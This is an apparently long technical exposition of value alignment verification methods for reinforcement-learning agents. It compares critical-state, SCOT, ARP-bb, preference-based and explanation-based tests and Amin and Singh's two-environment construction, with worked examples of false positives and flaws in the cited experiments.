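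A program that compares two lists would detect every omission, but it would still need a threshold for the agent's values, whose scale may differ from the tester's.

Whether the entropy definition is useful depends on how the agent was trained. A deterministic policy has zero entropy everywhere, so all its states would count as critical. Huang and colleagues trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards a policy for acting as randomly as it can while still earning a high return. The resulting policy has low entropy only where its choice of action matters. Even so, they found action values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to appear more random than it is.

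### SCOT's demonstrations without the answers

The critical-state test treats each state separately, so it cannot tell that a hundred forks all pose the same question. SCOT, the method that Brown and Niekum developed for choosing demonstrations, avoids most of this repetition by covering each necessary half-space constraint at least once. To turn its output into a test, the tester

1. runs SCOT with the tester's own reward weights, which gives a short list of optimal trajectories;
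2. removes the actions and keeps the states;
3. asks the agent for its action in each state, and fails it if any answer is not optimal.

The last step must accept every optimal action, not just the one in SCOT's demonstration. An aligned agent that chooses at random between two optimal actions in each of ten states has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the demonstrations in all ten.

On Brown and Niekum's 9 by 9 grids, a test made from SCOT's single-step demonstrations would have about 17 questions for 81 cells.

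Longer trajectories require more questions. SCOT is designed to use few trajectories, but a tester wants to query few states. Suppose one trajectory covers four half-spaces in twenty cells and another covers three in a single step. SCOT picks the first, but a tester would do better to pick the trajectory that covers the most new half-spaces per question. The extra questions in a longer trajectory can still be useful, because they show what the agent does after its first action.

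### States taken from the aligned reward polytope

The third heuristic, which *Value Alignment Verification* calls ARP-bb (for "aligned reward polytope, black box"), starts from the matrix test and skips the trajectories.

1. The tester builds the matrix Δ and removes its redundant rows, as in the matrix test.
2. The tester asks for the agent's action in each state that still has a row, and fails the agent if any answer is not optimal.

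A 9 by 9 grid where each cell has one optimal action out of four gives at most 243 rows, so removing redundant rows takes at most 243 small linear programs. SCOT needs a similar step, and then has to generate trajectories from every starting state and choose among them.

Asking for an action makes this saving but gives the tester less information than the row that the action stands for. A row compares two actions assuming that the agent follows the tester's policy afterwards, but an agent asked for an action chooses it based on how the agent itself will behave later.

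ARP-bb therefore has the same gap at Gate as SCOT with one-step demonstrations. Gate and Fork give the same constraint, so the program may keep Gate and drop Fork. If it does, the agent with weights (1, 0.2, 0.5) passes even though it goes to Y at Fork.

This agent fails the exact tests on the same row. If it reports its weights, the tester finds that 0.2 is less than 0.5. If the tester asks for a preference, the question specifies the continuation. The agent must choose between going from Gate through Fork to X and taking an even chance of X and Y. It values the path at 1.62 and the gamble at 2.835, so it chooses the gamble and fails.

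The following table lists the states each heuristic would select in the five-state environment and two larger versions of it, leaving out states without a real choice.

| Heuristic | Five states | With 100 more forks | With Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states, threshold 2 | Start | Start | Start |
| Critical states, threshold 1 | Start, Fork | Start and all 101 forks | Start, Fork |
| SCOT, long trajectories | Start, Fork | Start and one fork | Start, Fork, possibly Gate |
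| ARP-bb | Start, Fork | Start and one fork | Start, and either Fork or Gate |

Asking about all 101 forks is unnecessary if the agent is rational and has no ties, but it protects the tester when those assumptions fail. Suppose a trained network goes to X at 96 forks and makes a mistake at the other five. The critical-state test with a threshold of 1 is certain to catch this. SCOT and ARP-bb each select only one fork, so if every fork is equally likely to be selected, each has about a 5% chance of catching it.

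### The questions on the island

The same differences appear on a realistic layout, the island gridworld, where the tester wants the agent to reach a goal and stay out of the water. *Value Alignment Verification* marks the cells each heuristic selects. ARP-bb selects only two cells, and SCOT selects those along a trajectory that begins near the water. The critical-state heuristic selects many cells, and some of the questions are redundant because it uses only differences in value and doesn't account for what one answer implies about other cells.

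Two actions are weaker evidence here than the two preferences that verify the same agent exactly. Suppose one question is about a cell from which a dry route and a wet route to the goal are equally long. An agent that dislikes water as the tester does takes the dry route. An agent that cannot tell water from land and gives both a reward of −1 has no reason to prefer either route, so if it flips a coin, it passes this question half the time. If the tester instead asks which route it prefers, it has to answer that it has no preference, and it fails.

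More questions of the same kind would help catch an agent that breaks ties by coin flip. If the SCOT test's trajectory included three such cells, the agent would pass only one time in eight. More questions would not help if the agent always breaks ties in the same direction and the water is always on the other side.

### Random grids

*Value Alignment Verification* compared the heuristics more broadly in random gridworlds with different numbers of cells and features. Each configuration had 50 environments, and the agents came from 50 randomly sampled reward vectors. The critical-state test used a threshold of 0.2.

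The two exact tests, which use the agent's weights or its preferences, classified every agent correctly. Among the action tests, the critical-state test needed far more questions than the others, and its accuracy depended on a careful choice of threshold. The SCOT test used fewer questions and was almost always right. The paper's main text is inconsistent about how ARP-bb compares with SCOT. Judging by how the two tests are built, ARP-bb probably has shorter tests and more false positives, because SCOT also includes questions about the states that follow each choice.

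An aligned agent cannot fail an action test, so every error in these comparisons should be a false positive. A method with more false positives on the same agents must therefore have lower accuracy.

Overall accuracy can still make a test look better than it is. In the five-state environment, if each of an agent's weights is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, 17.5% of agents are aligned. A test that asks only about Start passes all of these, along with another 17.5% that would go to Y at Fork. It classifies 82.5% of agents correctly, but half of those it passes are misaligned.

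The problem is worse if aligned agents are rarer, as they probably are among random rewards on a large grid. If 1% of agents are aligned, a test that passes 1% of the misaligned ones is 99% accurate, and again half of the agents that pass are misaligned. A test that failed every agent would be just as accurate. A tester deciding whether to trust an agent learns more from the share of passing agents that are aligned than from the test's accuracy.

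The agents in these experiments are also easier to judge than many real ones. Randomly sampled weights almost never produce harmful ties, and each agent is rational by construction. A random reward tends to produce wrong actions in many cells, so a few questions will often find a wrong action. Random sampling seldom produces the hardest agents to judge, which share nearly all the tester's preferences and differ in one rare choice. Each configuration has at most 2,500 pairs of agent and environment. Even if a method made no errors in 2,500 independent trials with misaligned agents, its false positive rate for such agents could still be 0.12%, and the rate could be much higher for agents trained to resemble the tester.

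### Rebuilding the tests

Panigrahi and Patnaik published their reproduction of these results in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications of computational research. The work, done in Python, took about two months and needed only an ordinary processor. They spent the first month on the algorithms and heuristics for exact alignment, and the second on a larger set of actions and further experiments.

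Panigrahi and Patnaik report low rates of false positives and false negatives, which makes it unlikely that the original results came from a programming error. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Panigrahi and Patnaik consulted the original code and wrote to the original authors many times for clarification. They report that the code was cluttered with redundant files and that the hardest part of their work was understanding the heuristics that the tests borrow from earlier work.

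An action test that accepts every optimal action should have a false negative rate of zero, so any false negatives would come from the implementation. For example, a planner that stops slightly too early may give two equally good actions values of 4.5000 and 4.4999. A program that accepts only the higher-valued action will then fail aligned agents that choose the other. Treating values within a small tolerance as equal fixes this.

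Their experiments with nonlinear rewards extend the original ones, but how much they add depends on the grid. If every cell has exactly one feature, as in Brown and Niekum's grids, any function of the features assigns one number to each type of cell. A linear reward with those numbers as weights is identical, so the theory already covers this case.

Nonlinearity matters when a cell can have several features at once. Suppose an environment has three junctions, each with one exit to a plain area and another to an area that is wet at the first junction, steep at the second, and both at the third. The agent stays in whichever area it enters. The tester's reward per step is −1 for wet ground and −1 for steep, so the tester always prefers the plain area. Under a linear reward, an agent that dislikes wet ground and steep ground must also dislike the combination, so SCOT and ARP-bb drop the third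 junction as redundant.

An agent with a nonlinear reward can receive −1 for the wet area, −1 for the steep area and 1 for the area that is both. It passes the test by choosing correctly at the first two junctions, but at the third it goes to the wet and steep area, which lowers the tester's return by 18 with a discount factor of 0.9. The critical-state heuristic does not assume a linear reward, and it ranks the third junction first, with a gap of 9 against 4.5 for each of the others.

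A larger set of actions makes it harder to pass by guessing. If the agent can also move diagonally, it has eight moves instead of four, so where only one move is right, a random agent passes a question with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4. Each cell can also contribute up to seven rows to Δ instead of three. This requires more linear programming but not necessarily more questions, because one action covers every row for its state.

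The critical-state test is more sensitive to the change. In the cell beside the cliff, adding four harmless diagonal moves halves the gap from 2.5 to 1.25. A tester who keeps the threshold at 2 would then stop asking about the cliff, even though going over it is as bad as before.

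## A driving test when the human cannot write the reward down

Every test so far starts from the tester's reward weights, which determine the right answers. Few people could state such weights for driving, but most can watch two short clips of a car and say which they prefer. *Value Alignment Verification* turns a set of these preferences into a test that any number of agents can take.

1. A program asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories, and uses the answers to estimate how likely different reward weights are.
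2. It deletes duplicate questions.
3. It deletes each question whose two trajectories differ in estimated value by less than ε.
4. It deletes each question whose answer follows from the others, using the same linear programming as the matrix test.

The remaining questions form the test, and an agent passes if it makes the same choice as the person in all of them. The test uses the half-space constraints from these questions in place of the aligned reward polytope. The exact tests build that polytope by going through every state and action, which is impossible for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. The test makes the same assumptions about the agent as the exact preference test.

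### Questions that people can answer

A question can be informative in theory and useless in practice. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a program that has to learn how fast a household robot should move, anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. The obvious first question halves the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can tell these apart. Their method, which *Value Alignment Verification* uses for its first step, picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

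information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w).

H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin flip and 0 for an answer that is certain. H(answer) measures how uncertain the program's prediction of the person's answer is. The average measures how unsure the person would be when answering.

For example, suppose the program assigns equal probability to the weights (1, 0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0.2, 0.5) in the five-state environment, and the person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

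| Question | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One step in X, or one step in Y | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Fork to X, or Fork to Y, staying there | 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

An older method picks the question that should remove the largest volume of possible weights. This method gives all three questions the same score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under this method, no question can score higher than a question whose trajectories are identical.

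They also compared the two methods with 15 people in simulated driving and tossing tasks, and with 12 people and a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour produced by the weights this method learned. However, participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently, so their values were no longer entirely implicit when the questions began.

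Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the program should stop when no available question would provide enough information to justify the effort of answering it. They prove that this is optimal, but the proof assumes that the remaining questions are fixed in advance. A program that picks each question after seeing the previous answer can sometimes do better by continuing, because one answer can make a later question more informative. The rule also does not predict how accurate the resulting test will be or determine whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

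### What the epsilon filter removes

An epsilon-aligned agent may disagree with the person on close questions, so a test that includes them could fail it. To find the close questions, the program averages the reward weights it considers plausible into a single vector ŵ. If the person preferred trajectory A to trajectory B, the program keeps the question only if

ŵ·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ ε.

Suppose a person's weights are (1, 0.5, 0.2), though the person cannot state them, and the program has estimated them perfectly from four questions.

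| Preferred trajectory | Other trajectory | Gap in value |
|---|---|---|
| Start to G | Start through Fork to Y | 7.38 |
| Start to G | Start through Fork to X | 4.95 |
| Fork to X | Fork to Y | 2.7 |
| Start through Fork to X | Fork to Y | 2.25 |

With ε = 0, the filter removes no questions, and the exactly aligned agent with weights (1, 0.5, 0.49) fails the last one. That question is too strict because it compares trajectories the agent never has to choose between. With ε = 2.5, the filter removes that question, and only agents that take action a at Start and action c at Fork pass.

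With ε = 3, the filter also correctly removes the choice at Fork, because going to Y from there reduces the person's reward by only 2.7. The two remaining questions compare G with each detour, and an agent passes them exactly when it takes action a.

This result depends on applying the filter before removing redundant questions. The comparison of G with Y is redundant only while the question about Fork is in the test. If the program removed that comparison first, the filter would then remove the question about Fork, leaving only the comparison of G with X. An agent with weights (1, 0, 1.5) would pass that test but take the detour to Y, for a loss of 7.38.

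The filter is an approximation, because it measures the gap between two trajectories, whereas epsilon-alignment depends on how far the agent's own behaviour falls short of the best. With ε = 5, the filter keeps only the comparison of G with Y. An agent with weights (1, 1.5, 1.2) prefers Y to G and fails, but it would go to X, which falls short of the best by 4.95 under the person's reward. That is within the limit, so the failure is a false negative. If the person had never compared G with Y, the test would be empty and even an agent that takes the detour to Y would pass.

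Small mistakes can also add up. An agent that makes ten mistakes worth 0.4 each falls short by 4. With ε = 0.5, the filter removes every question about just one of these mistakes.

Removing questions can only let more agents pass. If the standard of alignment stays fixed, false negatives therefore become rarer and false positives more common. A higher ε also loosens the standard, so some of the newly passing agents may count as aligned.

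The filter can also remove answers that the person got wrong. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a hundred answers contain at least one error 99.4% of the time, and one error is enough to fail an agent that has exactly the person's weights. Because ŵ depends on all the answers, a mistaken answer that the others contradict will usually have a small or negative estimated gap, and the filter will remove it.

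An average can hide uncertainty. If half of the plausible weights put the gap at 3 and the other half at −1, the average is 1, so the question passes a filter with ε = 0.5 even though the person's answer is as likely to be wrong as right. *Value Alignment Verification* describes an alternative filter that uses the probability that the gap exceeds ε. The printed rule removes a question if this probability is below δ, and the paper concludes that every remaining question has a probability of at least 1 − δ. The threshold should be 1 − δ, because with δ = 0.05 the printed rule keeps a question with only a 6% chance of a large enough gap. The two filters gave similar results, so the experiments use the simpler one based on averages.

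The program could also use its estimated weights to write new questions instead of reusing the old ones. *Value Alignment Verification* reports that randomly generated questions made the tests so strict that almost no reward passed. For future work, it suggests comparing trajectories that are optimal under the estimated reward with random worse ones, which would be closer to the exact preference test.

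### The simulated driving study

The main experiment used a driving simulator in which the agent's car shares the road with another car. In Bıyık and colleagues' version of this task, the reward has four features: distance from the centre of a lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. A program simulated the person, using a hidden vector of reward weights drawn at random and scaled to length one.

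In each of ten replications, the program answered at least 1,000 questions. The tests used 10, 25, 50 or 100 of these answers, with ε between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.1. The agents were 100,000 reward functions drawn at random around the hidden weights, with the spread adjusted where possible so that 45% to 55% were aligned.

Accuracy rose consistently with the number of answers, but only slightly beyond 50. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them kept only six of the original 100 questions. If these results held for people, one person's answers to 50 questions, not many more than Bıyık and colleagues' participants answered, would produce a short test that could be used on any number of cars.

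The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound, partly because they are the best results from 2,040 combinations of settings and replications and may be far from typical.

The larger problem is how the study decided which agents were aligned. An agent counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden weights on every question that survived the epsilon filter, out of 1,000 or more. The study did not work out how each agent would drive or how much reward it would lose. The six-question test's perfect score therefore means that six answers were enough to predict whether an agent would get the whole pool right. This is good evidence that a long test of this kind can be shortened, but it does not show that the long test separates good drivers from bad ones.

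The test questions also came from the same pool that defined alignment. If both went through the same filter, an agent that counted as aligned could not fail, so the study could not detect aligned drivers who wrongly fail the test. Under such a definition, the agent with weights (1, 0.5, 0.49) in the five-state environment would have counted as misaligned.

When ε is small, this standard is extremely demanding. If the questions were random comparisons, an agent whose weights point only 0.12° away from the hidden ones would disagree with at least one of 1,000 answers half the time. To get a balanced set of agents, the study would have had to draw them about this close to the hidden weights, and the "misaligned" ones would probably drive almost exactly like the rest. A large ε can make the filter remove every question. All agents then count as aligned and pass, which also gives an accuracy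 of 100%, so an accuracy figure means little without the value of ε.

A simulated person is also easier to test with than a real one, because the answers all come from a single linear reward over the right features. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot policies, describes B-Pref, a benchmark in which simulated teachers make controlled kinds of errors. Testing the pipeline with such teachers would at least show which human errors it can tolerate.

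### The pilot with real preferences

*Value Alignment Verification* also includes a small pilot in which the authors gave their own preferences. The agents were again random reward functions, this time drawn around the average of the weights the program had inferred from their answers. To label an agent, the authors computed an optimal trajectory for its reward, watched it, and called the agent aligned if the driving looked reasonable.

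As ε increased, accuracy rose to a peak of 72% and then fell. It rose because the filter removed questions that aligned agents were failing. At an ε of about 1, most aligned agents passed. Beyond that, removing questions added more false positives than it eliminated false negatives. Unlike in the simulation, the labels did not change with ε, so the trade-off is easy to see.

The set of test agents was meant to be about half aligned, so guessing would have been right about half the time. An accuracy of 72% is better than that but far too low for licensing cars. If the test makes errors equally often on aligned and misaligned agents, 28% of the agents that pass are misaligned, or 78% if only a tenth of all agents are aligned. The true accuracy may be lower than 72%, because that figure is the best result over many values of ε, chosen and measured on the same agents.

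But some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. The paper describes its labelling procedure as unjustified, because it ignores states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches. A car that drives well on an open road may have a reward that makes it behave terribly after a skid. If the test fails that car, the label is wrong. "Looks reasonable" is also a looser standard than agreeing with someone's preferences, since two people can both drive reasonably and still disagree about how closely to follow the car in front.

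The 72% therefore measures how well two imperfect judgements agree. A better study would use drivers from outside the research team, collect their preferences and their verdicts on the driving separately, and start the car in awkward positions as well as ordinary ones. It should also test trained driving policies, since both experiments tested only reward functions. *Value Alignment Verification* lists a full user study as future work.

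### Checking the reasons for a choice

Preferences cannot separate two features that always occur together. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car that learns from examples in which the driver always stops for a person walking dogs. The examples never include a dog on its own. The car may learn to stop for people or dogs, as intended, or only for people with dogs. Both rules fit the examples, but under the second rule the car may not stop for a stray dog.

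The same thing happens with a linear reward. Suppose one feature counts the people the car fails to stop for, and another counts the dogs. If they always appear together in equal numbers, any two trajectories differ by the same amount d in both features, and the difference in value is

d × (w_person + w_dog).

The weights (−5, −5), (−10, 0) and (−20, 10) therefore lead to the same answer to every question, although an agent with the last weights gains reward by not stopping for a stray dog. Asking more questions of this kind does not help. Mahmud and colleagues found experimentally that ranking more than 128 trajectories for linear rewards, or 1,024 for nonlinear ones, did not improve the learned reward's predictions in new environments.

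In their alternative, REVEALE (short for "reward verification and re-alignment using explanations"), the tester asks the agent to explain its reward in a given state by listing numbers for how much each feature contributes. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, gives an example for the flawed car: 0.25 for pedestrians, 0.15 for dogs, 0.5 for pedestrians with dogs and 0.1 for other objects. The tester can see from the low number for dogs that stray dogs may be a problem, even without having seen the car meet one.

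The procedure alternates between testing and learning.

1. The agent estimates the most likely reward function from ranked trajectories.
2. The tester picks some states from those trajectories, and the agent reports its reward and its explanation for each one.
3. The tester approves or rejects each explanation. After a rejection, the tester either writes the correct explanation or chooses between the agent's explanation and one from another plausible reward function.
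4. The agent rules out reward functions that conflict with this feedback, picks the most likely one left, and goes back to the second step until the tester approves everything.

Value alignment verification can check behaviour in some situations missing from the training data, although Mahmud and colleagues say it cannot. For example, a tester who thinks of a stray dog can put one in a trajectory and ask about it. With an explanation, the tester has the advantage of not needing to think of the situation first.

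### What an explanation reveals

The simplest explanation is the gradient of the reward, which is how fast the reward changes as each feature changes. For a linear reward, the gradient is the weight vector and is the same in every state, so asking for this explanation is the same as asking for the weights in the matrix test.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that one correct explanation written by the tester is enough to identify a linear reward completely, but a tester who can write that explanation already knows the reward weights. Choosing between two explanations is more realistic for someone with implicit values. Mahmud and colleagues claim that about seven random pairs of explanations would eliminate 99% of the possible rewards. That claim relies on the same halving argument as the one for random preferences, and is too optimistic for the same reason.

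Approving an explanation is also riskier than it looks, because the procedure treats an approved explanation as exactly right. If the reward is linear, a person who glances at four numbers and approves them because they seem plausible has fixed all the reward's weights, up to scale.

Saliency maps, another common type of explanation, show only the size of each gradient and not its sign. A car that loses 5 for failing to stop for a dog has the same saliency map as one that gains 5. With four features, up to 16 different weight vectors share one map.

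Gradients can mislead the tester if the reward is nonlinear. Let p = 1 if a person is in the road and d = 1 if a dog is, with 0 otherwise. The intended penalty for not stopping is 10(p + d − pd), which equals 10 if either is present. The flawed penalty is 10pd, which equals 10 only if both are present. At the state in the training data, where p = d = 1, the gradients are as follows.

| Penalty | Gradient for person | Gradient for dog | Penalty for a stray dog |
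|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, 10(p + d − pd) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Flawed, 10pd | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The flawed reward appears to depend on both people and dogs, and the intended one appears to depend on neither. The gradient is zero for the intended reward because if either one disappears, the car must still stop for the other. A tester who trusted these explanations would approve the wrong car. LIME, a third type of explanation, fits a linear model to the rewards of similar states. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of p and d, it assigns 5 to people and 5 to dogs for both rewards, so the tester cannot tell the two rewards apart. The example from the later paper avoids the problem by having a separate feature for a pedestrian with dogs, but someone has to know to include that feature.

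### The REVEALE experiments

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small environments, three with linear rewards and two with nonlinear ones. In WaterWorld, the water is always in the same place during training, so the agent may learn to avoid those positions instead of water. LavaLand has lava that the agent never sees in training. DogWalk is the example with the dogs. AVNav is a route-planning task in which roads with good phone reception also tend to have many accidents. In CoinRush, the colours of coins and enemies are fixed in training but vary later.

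The following table gives the average reward in new environments when the tester chose between pairs of explanations. The baseline learned from ranked trajectories alone.

| | WaterWorld | DogWalk | LavaLand | AVNav | CoinRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| Gradient | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
| LIME | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −5.07 | 29.34 |
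| Saliency map | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
| True reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

Gradients and LIME came very close to the best possible result for linear rewards, as expected when the explanation contains the weights. They also helped with nonlinear rewards, so the failure in the example above is not inevitable. In CoinRush, however, the worst result with gradients was 17.7, well below the average of 29.11.

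In DogWalk, the agent did much worse with saliency maps than with no explanations, although Mahmud and colleagues conclude that REVEALE improves on the baseline with any type of explanation. The maps marked dogs as important but could not show whether meeting one was good or bad. A tester who checks only which features the agent attends to can therefore approve a dangerous agent.

The experiments measure how well the agent learned after receiving feedback. They don't report how often a tester would approve a misaligned reward or reject an aligned one, the errors a verification test has to limit. They also report no human participants. Each result averages 60 repetitions of 64 or 256 choices, so the tester was almost certainly a program that knew the true reward. If so, the results leave out mistakes a human tester might make, such as losing focus out of boredom or approving an explanation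 because it sounds sensible.

REVEALE also needs access to the agent's reward function, so it cannot test a driving policy without one. The 2024 paper proposes explanations in ordinary language, which would be easier for people to judge, and lets either a person or a program act as the critic. It reports no new experiments and leaves formal guarantees, which would have to allow for a critic who makes mistakes, to future work. An explanation in words would also have to be checked against the reward the agent acts on because, unlike a gradient, it is not calculated from that reward.

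### Studies with people

There is little research on people as testers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes two studies in which people explored a system or interacted with it in ways relevant to its alignment, and calls for more such studies. In one, Sanneman and Shah found two factors behind alignment, which they called feature alignment and policy alignment. These roughly correspond to what REVEALE and the driving test check.

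More recent studies have looked at people who design rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) object that *Value Alignment Verification* gives only a pass or a fail. They propose a score from −1 to 1 for how well a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of trajectories on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

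In one example, driving safely is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and crashing is worth −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time is worth 4, so the reward ranks risky driving above staying parked. A person who would rather leave the car parked agrees with the reward on five of the six pairs and disagrees on one, for a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The score is useful for comparing rewards during design, but it can be misleading for verification because it counts all six pairs equally, and the one wrong pair makes the car set off when it should stay parked.

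Eleven practitioners used the score to choose reward functions that matched a domain expert's preferences. Their success rate at picking rewards that led to good policies rose by 41% with the score, and 82% of them preferred having it. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), compared people who tuned a reward for a simulated lunar lander with and without the score. As in the driving pilot, one of the authors supplied the preferences, in this case by comparing 148 pairs of video clips.

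Another difficulty is that people overlook things they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it. The method looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them. The robot then names these features and asks for new demonstrations with them in mind. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the method recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking random questions did.

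The driving test has the same weakness. If someone compares clips without noticing how close the car comes to cyclists, their answers are not reliable evidence of how much that distance matters to them, and the resulting test may pass a car that drives too close. Naming the neglected features before asking for preferences might help, although Merker and colleagues studied learning from demonstrations, not verification.

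Asking people whether an agent seems aligned measures perceived alignment, not actual alignment. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured perceived alignment with a questionnaire that 601 people completed about six scenarios, including videos of a self-driving car and a household robot. This perception matters for whether people will accept a system. But a video shows only the situations the car happened to meet, and viewers can't tell from it whether the car stopped for the right reason.

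## Two test environments that cover every environment

A pass on the exact tests holds only in the tested environment, so the agent with weights (1, 1.05, 0) could pass despite preferring X to G. A tester who can build environments can check for such preferences directly. According to a theorem in *Value Alignment Verification*, two specially built environments are enough to verify a rational agent in every environment with the same states and rewards. The idea works for most agents, but the theorem has exceptions. Each of the two tests also requires the agent's whole policy, which contains an answer for every state.

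### Learning a reward by designing environments

The construction comes from Amin and Singh, who used it to learn an agent's reward. They separate two reasons why behaviour may not determine a reward. Experimental unidentifiability means the agent has not yet faced a choice that would distinguish two rewards. The weights (1, 0.5, 0.2) and (1, 1.05, 0) lead to the same behaviour in the five-state environment, but a direct choice between G and X would separate them. Representational unidentifiability means no environment can separate the rewards. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which are the same rewards shifted and rescaled. Constant rewards are also representationally unidentifiable, because an agent with such a reward may behave like any other agent.

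To remove the units, Amin and Singh rescale each reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1:

[R](s) = (R(s) − min R)/(max R − min R).

A constant reward becomes zero everywhere. On the island, where the goal, ordinary cells and water have rewards of 50, −1 and −50, the normalised rewards are 1, 0.49 and 0. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when their normalised forms are equal. (*Value Alignment Verification* prints the formula with the maximum subtracted in the numerator, which would give values from −1 to 0, but its proof uses the scale from 0 to 1.)

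A normalised reward can be read as a probability. A state with a normalised reward of 0.6 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best state and a 40% chance of the worst. Decision theorists use such gambles to measure how much a person values an outcome, and Amin and Singh build them into an environment. The best and worst states are absorbing. In every other state, the agent can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. For an agent with normalised reward r in that state,

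value of staying − value of gambling = γ(r − p)/(1 − γ).

So for any discount factor above zero, the agent stays if r is greater than p and gambles if r is less than p.

The learner first has to find out which states the agent considers best and worst, and then the value of every other state.

1. The learner groups the states into pairs and lets the agent stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair it prefers. The preferred states go into a new round of pairs until one state is left, and a similar knockout finds the worst state.
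2. The learner sets p to 0.5 in every other state and observes whether the agent stays or gambles. This halves the range of possible values for each state. The learner then sets each p to the middle of the remaining range and repeats.

One environment can include every pair of states compared in a round, or one gamble for every state. With 1,000 states, finding the best state takes 10 environments and finding the worst takes another 10. Four more then determine every normalised reward to within 0.05. In general, the number of environments grows with log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε.

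Amin and Singh exclude agents with constant rewards from this guarantee and let the learner give any answer for them. They point out that no method could avoid this exception, because an agent with a constant reward can behave identically to an agent with some other reward, so a method that always recognised the first would misjudge the second.

### From a small difference in reward to a small loss

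A tester only has to check that the agent's reward is close enough to the tester's own, and Lemma 2 in *Value Alignment Verification* gives a sufficient distance. If the two rewards differ in every state by at most

τ = ε(1 − γ)/2,

then a rational agent is epsilon-aligned in every environment with discount factor γ.

The proof relies on the fact that the discounted weights of all time steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). Replacing the tester's reward R with the agent's reward R′ therefore changes the value of any policy by at most τ/(1 − γ) = ε/2. Let π* be the tester's best policy and π′ the agent's. Since π′ is optimal under R′,

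V_R(π*) ≤ V_R′(π*) + ε/2 ≤ V_R′(π′) + ε/2 ≤ V_R(π′) + ε.

The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so one check of the rewards can cover every environment. It also doesn't require the reward to be linear in any features, only that the tester and the agent recognise the same states.

### The two environments

The tester normalises its own reward and picks two gambles for each state other than the best and the worst:

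p_low(s) = max([R](s) − τ, 0) and p_high(s) = min([R](s) + τ, 1).

Both test environments use Amin and Singh's layout. In one, every gamble has probability p_low, and the agent must stay in every state. In the other, every gamble has probability p_high, and the agent must take every gamble.

Suppose there are three states with rewards 0, 0.6 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 1. The tolerance τ is then 0.05, and the gambles offer a 55% and a 65% chance of the best state. The tester values staying in the middle state at 6, the first gamble at 0.6 + 9 × 0.55 = 5.55 and the second at 6.45, so the tester would stay in the first environment and gamble in the second. In the table below, the first three agents value the worst state at 0 and the best at 1.

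| Agent | With a 55% chance | With a 65% chance | Result | Largest loss in any environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the middle state at 0.62 | stays | gambles | pass | 0.18 |
| Values the middle state at 0.70 | stays | stays | fail | 0.9 |
| Values the middle state at 0.45 | gambles | gambles | fail | 1.35 |
| Tester's rewards times −1 | gambles | stays | fail | 9 |
| Same reward in every state | either | either | can pass | 9 |

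The last column assumes the same discount factor of 0.9. The losses come from a short calculation that is not in *Value Alignment Verification*. The first step brings the same reward whatever the agent does, and the later steps have a total weight of 9, so an agent that is wrong by δ about the middle state alone can lose at most 9δ. The loss approaches 9δ when the environment offers a gamble whose probability lies between the human's value for the middle state and the agent's, very close to the agent's.

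To see why the two right answers are usually enough, let m and M be the agent's rewards in the states that the tester considers worst and best, and let x be its reward in some other state. An agent that gives both right answers must have

p_low M + (1 − p_low)m ≤ x ≤ p_high M + (1 − p_high)m.

Since p_high is greater than p_low, this is possible only if M is at least as large as m. Then x lies between m and M, so the agent has the same best and worst states as the tester. If M is strictly greater than m, dividing by M − m shows that the agent's normalised reward lies between p_low and p_high, within τ of the tester's. The result then follows from Lemma 2.

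The test uses two gambles, one worth more than the state should be worth and one worth less, just as the two examples that teach a threshold lie on either side of it. The gambles bracket the correct value as a binary search would, but no search is needed.

### Aligned agents that fail

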